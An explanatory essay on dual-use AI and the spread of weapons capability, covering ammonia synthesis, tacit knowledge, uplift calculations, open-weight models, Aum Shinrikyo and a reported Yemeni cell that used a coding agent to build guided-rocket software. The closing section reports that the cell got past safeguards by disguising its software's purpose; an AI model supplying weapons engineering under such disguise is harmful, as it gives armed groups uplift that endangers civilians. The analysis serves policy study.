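# Dual-use AI and the spread of weapons capability

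## What dual use means and why general-purpose AI is a hard case

The term "dual use" has two senses. It can describe a technology, material or piece of knowledge that serves both civilian and military ends, or one that serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Examples include nuclear reactors, rocket engines and vaccine laboratories. In the past few years, officials and researchers have added general-purpose AI models to the list. These models learn from broad data and can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, reading images and planning research. A model that helps a start-up steer a delivery drone may also help an armed group steer its own drone. How much that help matters, and to whom, varies from case to case.

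Export control distinguishes civilian from military use. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 states coordinate their controls on conventional arms and related goods, follows this distinction. *Double-edged tech*, a brief by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), uses the export-control definition of dual-use items as those, including software, that can serve both civilian and military purposes. A licensing officer wants to know who the buyer is and whether the goods could end up in a weapon. Military use is not considered wrong in itself, and an ally's army may well get a licence.

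In the life sciences, dual use refers to work that could bring both benefit and harm. US rules on pathogen research, as CFG notes, apply the label to work that might affect public health, crops, animals, the environment or national security, even if it has no military connection. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, draw on the philosopher John Forge for a more general definition, under which something is dual use if its main purpose is good, or at least not bad, and it also has a harmful use that its developers did not intend. They trace the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s, but CoCom, the committee through which Western states restricted exports to the Eastern bloc during the Cold War, was already controlling commercial goods with military uses before then.

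A use of AI can fit one sense of the term without fitting the other. An army that translates captured documents with a commercial model puts a civilian product to military use, perhaps without harming anyone, while a ransomware gang does harm that isn't military. Lawmakers have not settled on either sense for AI. A 2023 US executive order used the term "dual-use foundation models" because of what such models might do for bioweapons, hacking, deception and self-replication, so it applied an export-control word mostly in the harm sense. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. CFG observes that the EU's AI Act does not call models dual-use.

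### Haber's ammonia

Crops and explosives both need nitrogen in a chemically reactive form. Air is mostly nitrogen, but neither farmers nor munitions makers can use that nitrogen directly. In 1913 over half the world's nitrogen production still came from saltpetre mined in the Chilean desert, according to *Nitrate Production in Latin America*, an entry in the First World War encyclopaedia 1914-1918-online. By then the German chemist Fritz Haber had found a substitute. On 13 October 1908 he filed a patent for making ammonia, a reactive nitrogen compound, from nitrogen and hydrogen. *Fritz Haber at one hundred fifty* (Friedrich, 2019) dates his demonstration of the process for the chemical company BASF to 2 July 1909. Carl Bosch then scaled up the process for industrial production, and BASF began building its first large works at Oppau in 1910.

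Haber said in his Nobel lecture that his motive for synthesizing ammonia was food. Erisman (2008), in *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world*, says that Haber also wanted raw material for explosives and left that motive out of the lecture. If so, ammonia synthesis, the standard example of dual use, does not meet Forge's definition, which requires that the developers did not intend the harm. It still meets the civilian-military definition, which does not depend on the developers' intentions.

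The second, military use came quickly with the First World War. Before 1914 the powder and explosives industry took one-fifth of Chile's nitrate exports, but once the war began, military purposes took almost four-fifths. Germany had bought about a third of those exports in 1913 and bought none by 1915 because of the British blockade. German industry replaced the missing nitrate with synthetic ammonia, which it converted into nitric acid, the starting point for most explosives. BASF and its rival Hoechst had begun laboratory studies of this conversion before the war, around 1912–1913, according to *Concentrated Nitric Acid and Expansion of the Nitrogen Industry*, a chapter in a history of the wartime nitrogen industry.

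The Nobel Prize's biographical page *Fritz Haber* credits the ammonia works with enabling Germany to prolong the war. 1914-1918-online repeats a stronger claim, that without synthetic nitrogen a shortage of munitions would have cost Germany the war by 1915, but only as something that "has been said". German firms also had other routes to nitric acid, through calcium cyanamide and ammonia from coke ovens. Haber's contribution was therefore the difference between what Germany could make with his process and without it, which is less than the whole supply of shells and much harder to calculate.

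The two uses also competed for the same ammonia. *200 Years of Pioneering Spirit*, from KIT, the successor to Haber's old school in Karlsruhe, links the diversion of ammonia to fertiliser shortages, crop failures and roughly 800,000 German deaths from malnutrition. The blockade kept out food as well as saltpetre, so the diversion cannot account for all of those deaths. Military demand also built civilian capacity. Friedrich judges that the German chemical industry could never have expanded as it did in a peacetime economy, because state war loans paid for much of the growth. By June 1920 the wartime works at Leuna were making fertiliser. In *Award ceremony speech*, Ekstrand (1920) presented Haber with the Nobel Prize for improving agriculture and did not mention explosives.

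Erisman estimates that fertiliser from the Haber-Bosch process fed 48% of humanity by 2008. The same article links the process to 100–150 million deaths in the armed conflicts of the twentieth century. The death figure is much less reliable because it comes from a website's tally of war deaths, and many of those people would have died without the process, since Chilean saltpetre and coke ovens also supplied nitrogen for explosives. Subtracting one figure from the other would not show whether the patent should have been licensed.

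### Objects, knowledge and skill

Haber's case involves both objects and knowledge that can be dual-use, and governments can stop objects from spreading much more easily. Ammonia and saltpetre are objects, and the Royal Navy could keep saltpetre out of Germany by stopping ships. The chemistry is knowledge. Haber and his collaborator Robert Le Rossignol published it in a journal article in 1913, with detailed drawings of the equipment, and a blockade could not take the article away from readers who already had it.

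Skill is what people can do, and it spreads when skilled people move. Bosch's team had to run a hot gas under enormous pressure day after day, and to replace a rare catalyst with a cheap one, which they did using impure iron. Haber remarked in 1910 that his own laboratory had tested pure iron a hundred times. BASF had the skill to use the impure catalyst some seventy years before chemists fully understood the role of the impurities, in the 1980s. Haber's own skill was also dual-use. In April 1915 he directed the chlorine attack at Ypres, and he then turned his research institute into a centre for chemical weapons.

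An AI model belongs in all three categories. It is an object, a file of numbers that costs almost nothing to copy. It holds a great deal of knowledge from the texts in its training data. It also exercises skill when it writes a program, runs it and corrects the errors. Until recently, a state or an armed group that lacked a skill had to train or hire people, which took years and left traces. Now it can get some of that skill by downloading a model or subscribing to one. It cannot get all of it this way, because a model mainly does the part of a job that can be done on a computer, and much laboratory and workshop practice is tacit knowledge, which written instructions do not fully convey.

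### Three kinds of AI system

In discussions of weapons, "AI" covers systems that have little in common. A specialised military system, such as a program that picks out armoured vehicles in drone video, does one job for one kind of customer. It may be very dangerous, but its purpose is clear, and an arms-control official can treat it much like any other weapon component.

A biological design tool is also specialised, but it is made for civilian science, where it predicts or generates proteins, genomes or other biological structures. Its dual use is narrow but deep. A tool for designing therapies may also provide information about toxins or pathogens, but its user needs to know enough biology to pose the problem and judge the result. Chemistry has similar tools. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) recounts how a drug-discovery model suggested 40,000 possible chemical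 weapons in six hours. These were only candidate molecules, and turning one into a weapon would take much more work.

A general-purpose model has neither the single purpose nor the expert audience. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, explains the difference through the cost of conversion, meaning what it takes to turn a civilian capability into a military one. With a narrow model that cost is high, since a system trained to sort parcels is no help in planning an air raid. A general model can switch domains cheaply. Hickey's examples are mundane: a model for medical diagnosis adapts to battlefield triage, one for customer support to intelligence analysis, one for commercial logistics to military supply. His worry is mainly about states, which find it hard to read each other's intentions when the same model does both jobs. (The term for how easily an outsider can tell the uses apart is distinguishability,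 and arms-control agreements lean on it heavily.)

The argument is plausible, but it rests on examples. Hickey, who works at OpenAI, does not measure conversion costs, and he lists several that a flexible model does not remove: joining the model to military hardware, testing it for military tasks and making it compatible with existing defence systems. The Ploughshares Monitor reported in 2023 that experts disagreed about how easily militaries could adapt civilian AI. Since then, the range of work that one model can do has grown. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, also at OpenAI, write in *AI and International Security* (2026) that the boundary between narrow and general systems is blurring as general models take over specialised functions. If they are right, the first of the three kinds will get harder to identify.

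The direction of transfer between military and civilian use has also changed. The US Department of Defense built the Global Positioning System, and civilian products followed. With AI, the commercial sector makes most of the advances and armed forces adapt them. The Ploughshares Monitor attributes this to heavy investment in civilian AI and pressure to keep releasing better models. A general model has customers in nearly every industry, and no defence ministry can offer a market of that size. Civilian inventions have changed war before. Pruet and colleagues cite the electric telegraph and the marine chronometer, which let navies determine their longitude. The chronometer is a less clear example than they suggest, because naval captains joined merchants in petitioning the British Parliament for a longitude prize.

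As a result, the people who decide how a model works are often not thinking about weapons. Small and medium-sized firms told Boulanin and colleagues that dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority. Considering military use does not necessarily prevent it, either. DJI, the leading maker of commercial drones, has said publicly that it opposes any weaponisation of its products, but both sides in the war in Ukraine have flown them in great numbers.

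### Uplift, open weights and proliferation

Uplift is how much more a person or group achieves with AI than with their other resources alone. People forget to account for what users can achieve without AI. Suppose 30 of 100 novices finish a laboratory task with a search engine and textbooks, and 35 of another 100 finish it when they also have a model. The uplift is five percentage points, however impressive the model's answers look. Uplift also depends on the user, since an expert may gain nothing from advice that greatly improves a beginner's chances.

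Real cases rarely show what would have happened without the technology. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that criminals had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to carry out parts of ransomware operations, including choosing which data to steal and how much to demand. Boulanin and colleagues take this as evidence that AI strengthens actors who would otherwise have needed more skill and more people. They are probably right, but the case doesn't show how far the criminals would have got without the tool. Haber's effect on the war is hard to estimate for the same reason.

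An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, called weights. Meta did this with Llama 2 in 2023. Anyone who downloaded it can run it on their own machines, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and Meta cannot take the copies back. Users reach a closed model only through the company's servers, so the company can refuse a request or close an account. Publishing weights resembles publishing Haber's 1913 paper, except that the model can also do some of the engineering work that Bosch did.

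Nuclear policy distinguishes two forms of proliferation. Horizontal proliferation is the spread of a weapon to more actors, such as North Korea, which tested its first nuclear device in 2006. Vertical proliferation means expanding or improving existing arsenals, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they moved from atomic to hydrogen bombs. The public mostly worries that AI will spread weapons horizontally, to lone terrorists or small states, but vertical proliferation may matter as much. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up research on undersea sensing tenfold by 2030, so that a century of progress takes a decade and submarines designed to stay hidden for their whole service lives can no longer do so. In this thought experiment, which is not a forecast, the nuclear balance shifts even though no new actor acquires a weapon.

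### Whether the concept still guides policy

Three ordinary products show how little the bare definition decides.

A coding assistant is dual-use in both senses. It can help write payroll software or a drone's flight code, and the criminals in Anthropic's report used one for extortion. Yet export rules may not cover it, because the Wassenaar Arrangement and the EU's dual-use regulation, as CFG points out, exempt software that is "generally available to the public".

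Open-source autopilots such as ArduPilot and PX4 keep a small aircraft stable and fly it from point to point. Farmers and surveyors rely on them, but the same software can fly an armed aircraft with almost no changes, because flying to a chosen point is the same task whatever the aircraft carries. The code has been public for years, so a government would achieve little by restricting it now. The uplift from an AI model that helps someone set up an autopilot should therefore be measured against what they could already do with the free software.

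A photo-location model uses vegetation, road markings and buildings to estimate where someone took a picture. A reporter checking footage of a massacre and an artillery officer studying an enemy soldier's selfie may ask it the same question and get the same answer. The harm comes from what the officer does next, so a filter that checks only the request cannot distinguish the two uses.

All three fit the definition, but so do kitchen knives, so a critic can fairly ask what use it is. Boulanin and colleagues discuss this objection using the example of Toyota pick-up trucks, which became the favourite vehicle of the terrorist organisation ISIS, though no one proposed controlling pick-ups as weapons. They reply that AI differs because it has lowered the barrier to some sophisticated attacks, lets attackers operate at far larger scale, and might introduce new ways to do harm. The first two points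 have decent support in fraud, hacking and propaganda, while the third rests on a single experiment in which a model designed toxic molecules. Even if all three points hold, they explain why AI deserves more attention than trucks, but not which AI an official should worry about.

In export control, the term "dual-use" covers a very broad range of goods, and specialists then set technical thresholds to decide which of them to control. For example, governments require export licenses for machine tools that cut more precisely than a stated limit, because makers of certain weapon parts need that precision and most workshops do not. The concept guides policy well enough as long as someone sets those thresholds.

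General-purpose AI makes the second step difficult. A machine tool has one precision that an inspector can measure, but a model has thousands of abilities. Some exceed any sensible threshold, others fall below it, and tests may miss some altogether. Officials therefore need a narrower claim than that the whole model is dual-use, for instance that it raises a novice's chance of completing a specified dangerous task by more than a stated amount. They also need a test that could show the claim to be false. CFG doubts that the bodies that police chemical weapons or sensitive exports have the expertise to run such tests, and governments have set up AI safety institutes partly to provide it.

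## What makes weapons costly and which of those costs AI lowers

The parts of a weapon are often a small share of its price. People also have to understand how it works, design it, find the materials, build it and test it, and someone has to pay and coordinate them. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis gives a list of requirements for a nuclear bomb, which he calls incomplete, that includes enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists, chemists, computing power, processing plants, a test site and an institution that can manage a very large construction project. A rocket requires less, but it still takes some of each of seven inputs: written knowledge, expert labour, tacit knowledge, materials, manufacture, testing and organisation. AI lowers the cost of some of these inputs a great deal and of others hardly at all.

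### What a model can replace

Language models are at their best with written knowledge, which is also where weapon makers needed the least help. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons, recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about such weapons and asked them to design one using only unclassified sources. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* reports that they succeeded in this "Nth Country Experiment". Unclassified sources were therefore enough for a design on paper sixty years ago, at least for trained physicists with time to spare. A model shortens the reading and can explain it to people with less training.

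AI may also provide information that isn't publicly available. Peter Bergen reports in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, that the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 models about weapons of mass destruction and judged that 15 of them went beyond publicly available information. This doesn't show whether anyone could have built more with the answers than without them, which laboratory trials with novices try to measure.

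AI probably saves the most on expert labour. MacKenzie and Spinardi write in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated. Much engineering work consists of calculating, drafting, programming and checking. Ordinary software took over part of this work decades ago, and AI models now do a good deal of the rest.

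AI helps less with materials. A model can help a buyer search for suppliers or suggest a substitute, but it can't enrich uranium, and a supplier can still refuse to sell. Manufacture falls in between, since a model can write the program for a machine tool and help diagnose a fault, but the workshop still needs to have the machine tool.

Simulation can replace some testing, but only if there are real results to check it against. Dennis cites research showing that the United States ran 10 to 30 percent of its nuclear tests to check its computer simulations rather than to try out a particular weapon. A newcomer has no past test results to use this way. Testing is much less of an obstacle for small drones, because a crash costs a few hundred dollars and the builder can fly again the next day.

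Organising a weapons project means recruiting and paying people, keeping secrets and deciding what to do when something fails. A model can draft the schedule, but it has little influence on whether the project's leader listens to advice. It may also reduce the number of people a project needs, and a smaller group is easier to manage and hide.

### The arithmetic of a cheaper input

A purely illustrative calculation shows how these differences limit the total saving. Suppose AI makes a share *s* of a programme's cost *k* times cheaper. The unaffected part still costs 1 − *s*, and the cheaper part now costs *s*/*k*. As a fraction of the old cost, the new total is

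(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k* = 1 − *s*(1 − 1/*k*).

If *s* is 0.3 and *k* is 10, the programme costs 73% of what it did before. Even if the AI did its part for free, the programme would still cost 70%. Amdahl's law applies the same arithmetic to computing, where the part of a program that can't be sped up limits how fast the whole program can run.

How many more actors can then afford the weapon depends on how many were just short of the old price. Suppose that the number able to pay varies as cost to the power −1.5, so that each cut in price brings in a growing crowd of poorer states and groups. At 73% of the old cost, the number rises by a factor of 0.73 to the power −1.5, or about 1.6, which means 60% more actors. Other values give very different answers:

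| Share of cost affected (*s*) | Times cheaper (*k*) | New total cost | Increase in actors able to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 91% | 15% |
| 0.3 | 10 | 73% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 100 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 10 | 46% | 221% |

Making AI's part of the work a hundred times cheaper instead of ten times barely changes the total cost, but doubling the share of the cost that AI affects more than triples the increase in actors who can afford the weapon. Debates about weapons and AI should therefore focus less on how cheaply AI can do the engineering and more on how much of a weapon's cost is engineering. That share may be small for a nuclear programme, which needs processing plants. It could be large for a small guided drone, whose parts are cheap and whose software is hard to write. The exponent is a guess, and using −1 instead of −1.5 lowers the increase in actors from 60% to 37%. Both figures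 count actors who could afford the weapon, whether or not they want it.

Cost is a poor measure when the main problem is failure. A biological weapon, for example, harms nobody unless its makers succeed at every step from obtaining the agent to releasing it. If a group has a 20% chance of success at one step and a 5% chance of completing all the others, its overall chance is 1%. If AI raises the chance at that one step to 80%, the overall chance becomes 4%. The risk has quadrupled, but 96 attempts in 100 still fail. Even guaranteed success at that step would raise the overall chance only to 5%, so a striking result on a single laboratory task can't be read as the probability of an attack.

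That example assumes that AI helps with only one step, but a general-purpose model would probably help with several. If a project has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole project succeeds about 3% of the time. If a model raises each step's chance to 70%, the project's chance rises to about 17%, even though no single improvement would look dramatic in a test.

Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. Ten independent attempts with a 1% chance of success each give roughly a 10% chance of at least one success, and ten at 4% give about 34%. The increase is smaller if a group keeps making the same mistake, because its attempts aren't independent.

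### Money, organisation and drones

Political scientists had explanations for the slow spread of weapons long before language models. Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that adopting a new way of fighting takes both the money to buy or build the technology and the organisational capacity to change recruiting, training and operations. His cases, as described in Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of the book, include aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons. Carriers require a great deal of money and organisational capacity, and most navies countered them with submarines and anti-ship missiles rather than build their own. Nuclear weapons require enormous sums but relatively little reorganisation. Even so, many states that could have built them relied on an alliance with the United States instead.

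Suicide bombing costs little money, but a group has to find people willing to kill themselves, and it loses their experience when they die. Al-Qaeda adopted it, while older organisations with settled habits, such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, did not. Critics in H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, object that a group's size would have been a better proxy for its flexibility than its age, which Horowitz used. This objection weakens the evidence from terrorism but does not affect the evidence from carriers and nuclear weapons.

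AI mostly lowers the financial costs in Horowitz's account, by making expert labour cheaper. He already expected nuclear weapons to become more affordable as information spread and more scientists gained experience, and AI would have the same effect. Because AI helps less with organisation, his theory implies that groups will first use it for things they already know how to do. Some early evidence supports this. Bergen describes interviews by Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University with 27 former members of the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram, who had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. The group already had long experience of both. Members of Islamic State had come to teach them how to use AI, so even the skill of using a chatbot spread partly through face-to-face training.

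A second theory puts more weight on industry. In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?*, Gilli and Gilli (2016) argue that advanced weapons require laboratories, test facilities and experience that a country can't easily borrow from other fields, and that using them also requires organisation and infrastructure. They examined three types of military drone and found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt them. They concluded that fears about the spread of drone warfare were greatly exaggerated.

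The same two scholars made more specific predictions in The Diplomat's *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016), several of which now look wrong. They expected only the most advanced and wealthiest countries to field drones that could affect the balance of military power. They pointed out that Turkey had failed to build its own version of the Predator, a twenty-year-old American drone, and that Iran had a long history of faking military hardware. They wrote that terrorists would get better value from mortars and car bombs. Four years later, Turkish drones helped Azerbaijan defeat Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh. Russia has since launched thousands of Iranian-designed drones at Ukraine, where both armies also fly small commercial ones.

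Gilli and Gilli have a partial defence. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022), which they both co-wrote, describes drones as another round in a long contest between hiding and finding in air warfare. They had also warned in The Diplomat that drones were vulnerable to gunfire and simple electronic countermeasures. Soldiers in Ukraine do bring down a great many that way, but an army can afford to lose cheap drones. Their 2016 analysis was about large aircraft with satellite links and trained crews, and it may well have been right about what those cost, but the drones that spread were much simpler. *The Proliferation of Drone Warfare*, in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, applied Horowitz's theory and came closer, concluding that drones might be easier to adopt than other high-tech weapons.

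A militia with a good AI model won't match a major power's missile programme, but it may not need to. It is easy to make the same mistake with AI by judging the militia against that standard.

### Skill that nobody wrote down

The third explanation for slow spread is tacit knowledge. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who developed the idea, summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* gives MacKenzie and Spinardi's more exact definition of it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be)" put into words or symbols.

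MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that this kind of skill is crucial to building the bomb, drawing on the history of nuclear programmes and designers' recollections. They say that if a generation of designers died without successors, later designers would have to reinvent much of it. Their best-known case is the Soviet bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Soviet scientists set out to copy it but still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original.

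Some of those four years went into building a nuclear industry in a country wrecked by war, so they don't measure tacit knowledge alone. Dennis also cites Livermore, the US weapons laboratory that opened in 1952. Its designers had all the written knowledge from Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed, and one didn't even knock down the tower that held the device. Livermore had deliberately chosen unfamiliar designs and materials, so a lack of tacit knowledge may not fully explain these failures either. Still, both cases suggest that written knowledge isn't enough, and so does Pakistan's. According to news reports that Dennis cites with some caution, China gave Pakistan bomb blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982, and this help seems to have done little to speed up its programme.

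The skill is also scarce. Dennis writes that a US weapons laboratory needs about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and that the country had only about 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War. Designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi in the 1990s that their simulation programs, some up to a million lines long, had not removed the need for human judgement.

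None of this stops a determined state. Dennis calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper, and MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that someone willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly. Equipment can also replace tacit knowledge. Dennis's example is PCR, the standard method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine to do it.

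A model trained on text can help with some tacit knowledge, because MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition covers two kinds. Some skill can't be put into words, such as the feel of a tool in the hand. Other knowledge is unwritten only because nobody took the trouble to write it down, or is scattered across forum posts that a beginner would never find. A model can collect those posts, and it can suggest what went wrong from a photograph of a failed attempt.

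Models are clearly getting better at giving some of the advice that an experienced colleague would give. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from a research group that measures AI progress, includes a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Assembling furniture is very different from growing a laboratory culture, though, and the person still has to do the work.

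In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) studied past programmes, including the huge American and Soviet ones, and found that having the right information and experts did not guarantee success. Much also depended on how managers organised the work and on the social environment in which scientists did it. Secrecy made the work harder because it stopped people from sharing what they knew. In her 2015 book of the same title, she describes bioweapons development as difficult, slow and expensive, and says that it rarely produces the results its sponsors expect, whatever they invest.

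A model could ease the secrecy problem, because someone in a covert programme can ask it a question that would be too risky to ask an outside expert. It would help much less with bad management. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an otherwise appreciative summary of the book, raises the broader objection that Ouagrham-Gormley may be too optimistic that her barriers will survive advances in biotechnology. Her evidence comes mainly from programmes of the last century, so it can't settle whether the barriers will last.

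### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had most of the inputs that money can buy. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, and it spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. The head of its biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had gone on to doctoral studies in virology. Bleek draws on the research for *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which included interviews with key members of the cult, some of them on death row.

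The biological programme harmed nobody, as far as anyone knows. In 1990 the cult tried to make botulinum toxin, a powerful poison that bacteria produce, and sprayed its product from trucks near targets that included two US naval bases and the Imperial Palace. Danzig and colleagues estimate that the cult made 450 tonnes of it in total. The product had no effect on the mice the cult tested it on, and a member who fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned showed no sign of illness. The cult then turned to anthrax, with no better results.

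Bleek thinks Aum most likely never had a dangerous strain of either organism. Even with one, the cult would probably have struggled to grow it, avoid infecting its own members, and spread it effectively. This is the chain case from the worked example, with several weak steps at once. It also shows why repeated attempts may add little, since Aum tried for years but probably had the same basic problem every time.

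Aum's chemists did better than its biologists. They made sarin, a nerve agent, which the group used to kill 13 people on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) describes how Danzig explained the difference at the launch of the report's first edition. Growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", he said, whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe. The head of the biological programme had studied viruses and lacked practical experience with bacteria. Even with sarin, though, Aum killed far fewer people than it had hoped to, despite its wealth and trained scientists.

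A good AI model might not have saved Aum's anthrax programme. A model could have explained that the cult's anthrax was a harmless vaccine strain, but two key members told the interviewers that the people working on the project already knew this. Their testimony contradicts a popular account that Aum failed because nobody realised it. They had a plan to make the strain dangerous, which Bleek considers almost certainly beyond their abilities. The cult had also ignored the evidence from its own mice. It dismantled its facilities when it feared a police raid, and it changed direction when its leader, Shoko Asahara, changed his mind. He eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Giving him bad news from a model could also have been dangerous, since his followers had already killed one disillusioned member who tried to leave.

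A better-run group could learn more from its failures, and a model might matter most here because it could help people work out why their last attempt failed. Bleek warns that Aum's trouble came as much from bungling as from the difficulty of the task, and that later groups may be less inept.

Other groups have fit the pattern so far. Bergen notes that Islamic State had some 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's, yet it produced only crude chlorine devices and weak mustard gas. Simpler methods have usually killed more people. The gunman at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando killed 49 people in 2016, about ten times as many as the 2001 anthrax letters did, although the FBI found that one of the leading US biological weapons researchers had sent the letters. Bergen still expects AI and synthetic biology to put pathogens within terrorists' reach, largely because leaders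 of the AI industry say so. They may be right, and the past failures he describes mostly predate useful models, but tests would be better evidence than their warnings.

### The price of the AI itself

Training the best AI models costs developers more and more, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability is falling as algorithms improve and chips get cheaper. The falling cost matters more for weapons, because someone seeking a certain kind of help only needs a model good enough to give it. Epoch AI reported in January 2025 that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models.

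In the worked example, cheaper AI raises *k*, but further increases soon make little difference to the total cost. Cutting a nuclear programme's AI bill by another nine-tenths would barely change what the programme costs. Software attacks are the exception, because nearly all their cost is labour that a computer can do, so *s* is close to 1 and the total can keep falling as *k* rises. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each.

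It also matters how long a capability stays in closed models before anyone can download something similar. Epoch AI compares models on an index that combines many tests into one score. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, so open models have not been catching up on this measure, though a change that small may mean nothing.

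The lag is longer in some fields. Epoch found open models 6 to 7 months behind in cyber capabilities and about 7 months behind on the furniture test. The overall estimate of four months may also be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearly eight months. The private tests may be biased against open models, though, since testers often run these models through outside hosting companies, which may not run them at full quality.

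On these figures, a company that discovers a dangerous ability in its closed model in January should expect a comparable open-weight model between May and September. That leaves very little time to prepare, which is why policy on publishing weights is so contentious. The estimate assumes that companies such as Z.ai will keep releasing their best models, which they could stop doing at any time.

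## AI in the design and guidance of conventional weapons

An unguided rocket goes roughly where its crew points it. To make a rocket or drone reach a chosen spot, engineers add guidance, navigation and control code, or guidance software for short. The navigation part estimates where the vehicle is, the guidance part calculates a route to the destination, and the control part moves the fins or adjusts the motors to keep the vehicle steady and on course. A flight computer repeats these steps many times a second. Satellite launchers and parcel drones need the same kind of code.

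Few people have been able to write guidance software. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) lists some of the difficulties, including wind, hardware that varies from one unit to the next, delays, moving targets and jamming. These problems can all look the same from the ground, because each makes the vehicle miss. Engineers learn to tell them apart by flying, failing and studying the data, and much of what they learn is tacit. Armed groups also have to compete with aerospace companies for the few people who have this knowledge. But most of the job is writing and correcting code, so a model that programs well can do a large part of it.

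### The cell in Yemen

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Six involved conventional weapons, a kind of misuse that Anthropic had not identified before. The most advanced was in northern Yemen, where a cell was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles called R2000. One version of the R2000 was to carry a hypersonic glide vehicle, which manoeuvres through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound.

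The cell used Claude Code in place of software engineers. Its members ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Claude adapted an open-source autopilot to cheap commercial hardware, tuned it and ran a simulated flight. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the cell disguised the software's purpose and got enough help to carry on.

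The cell then test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours the cell returned to Claude to ask what had gone wrong. Aum Shinrikyo's biologists, by contrast, had ignored the evidence from their own mice for years. Nothing public shows whether Claude's diagnosis was right, and Anthropic has no evidence that the cell ever fielded a working weapon.

Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the cell had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline and needs neither Claude nor commercial engineering software. A ban prevents further help from the model, but users can keep using the code it has already written.

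Much less is certain about the ballistic missile and the glide vehicle than about the rocket. The 2,000 km range is the cell's stated goal, and a missile that flies that far also needs large motors, fuel and a structure that survives the flight. Anthropic had only limited visibility into the programmes as a whole. Akash Shah's *AI Bypassing the Expertise Barrier* (2026), published by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes the case as the first publicly documented one at this scale in which a non-state group replaced an engineering team with a commercial coding agent to improve the precision and range of ballistic missiles. That claim goes further than the evidence, because the only weapon the cell is reported to have fired was a rocket that seems to have failed, and nobody has shown that Claude's code made any missile more precise.

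Shah treats the cell as part of the Houthi movement, which controls northwestern Yemen. Anthropic's summary of the case places it in northern Yemen without naming the movement. If the cell was Houthi, it had considerable expertise and foreign hardware to build on. West Point's Combating Terrorism Center study *Assessing the Houthi War Effort Since October 2023* attributes the movement's military development partly to close mentoring by Iran's Revolutionary Guards and the Lebanese group Hezbollah. Andreas Krieg of King's College London, in The Korea Times' *How are Yemen's Houthis attacking Saudi Arabia so effectively?* (2026), adds that former Yemeni military engineers and a growing number of locally trained specialists have made the knowledge last. Conflict Armament Research's *Analysing Houthi Missile Components* documents more than 800 missile and drone parts from ships seized in the Red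 Sea in 2024 and 2025, and finds that Iranian supplies were still arriving.

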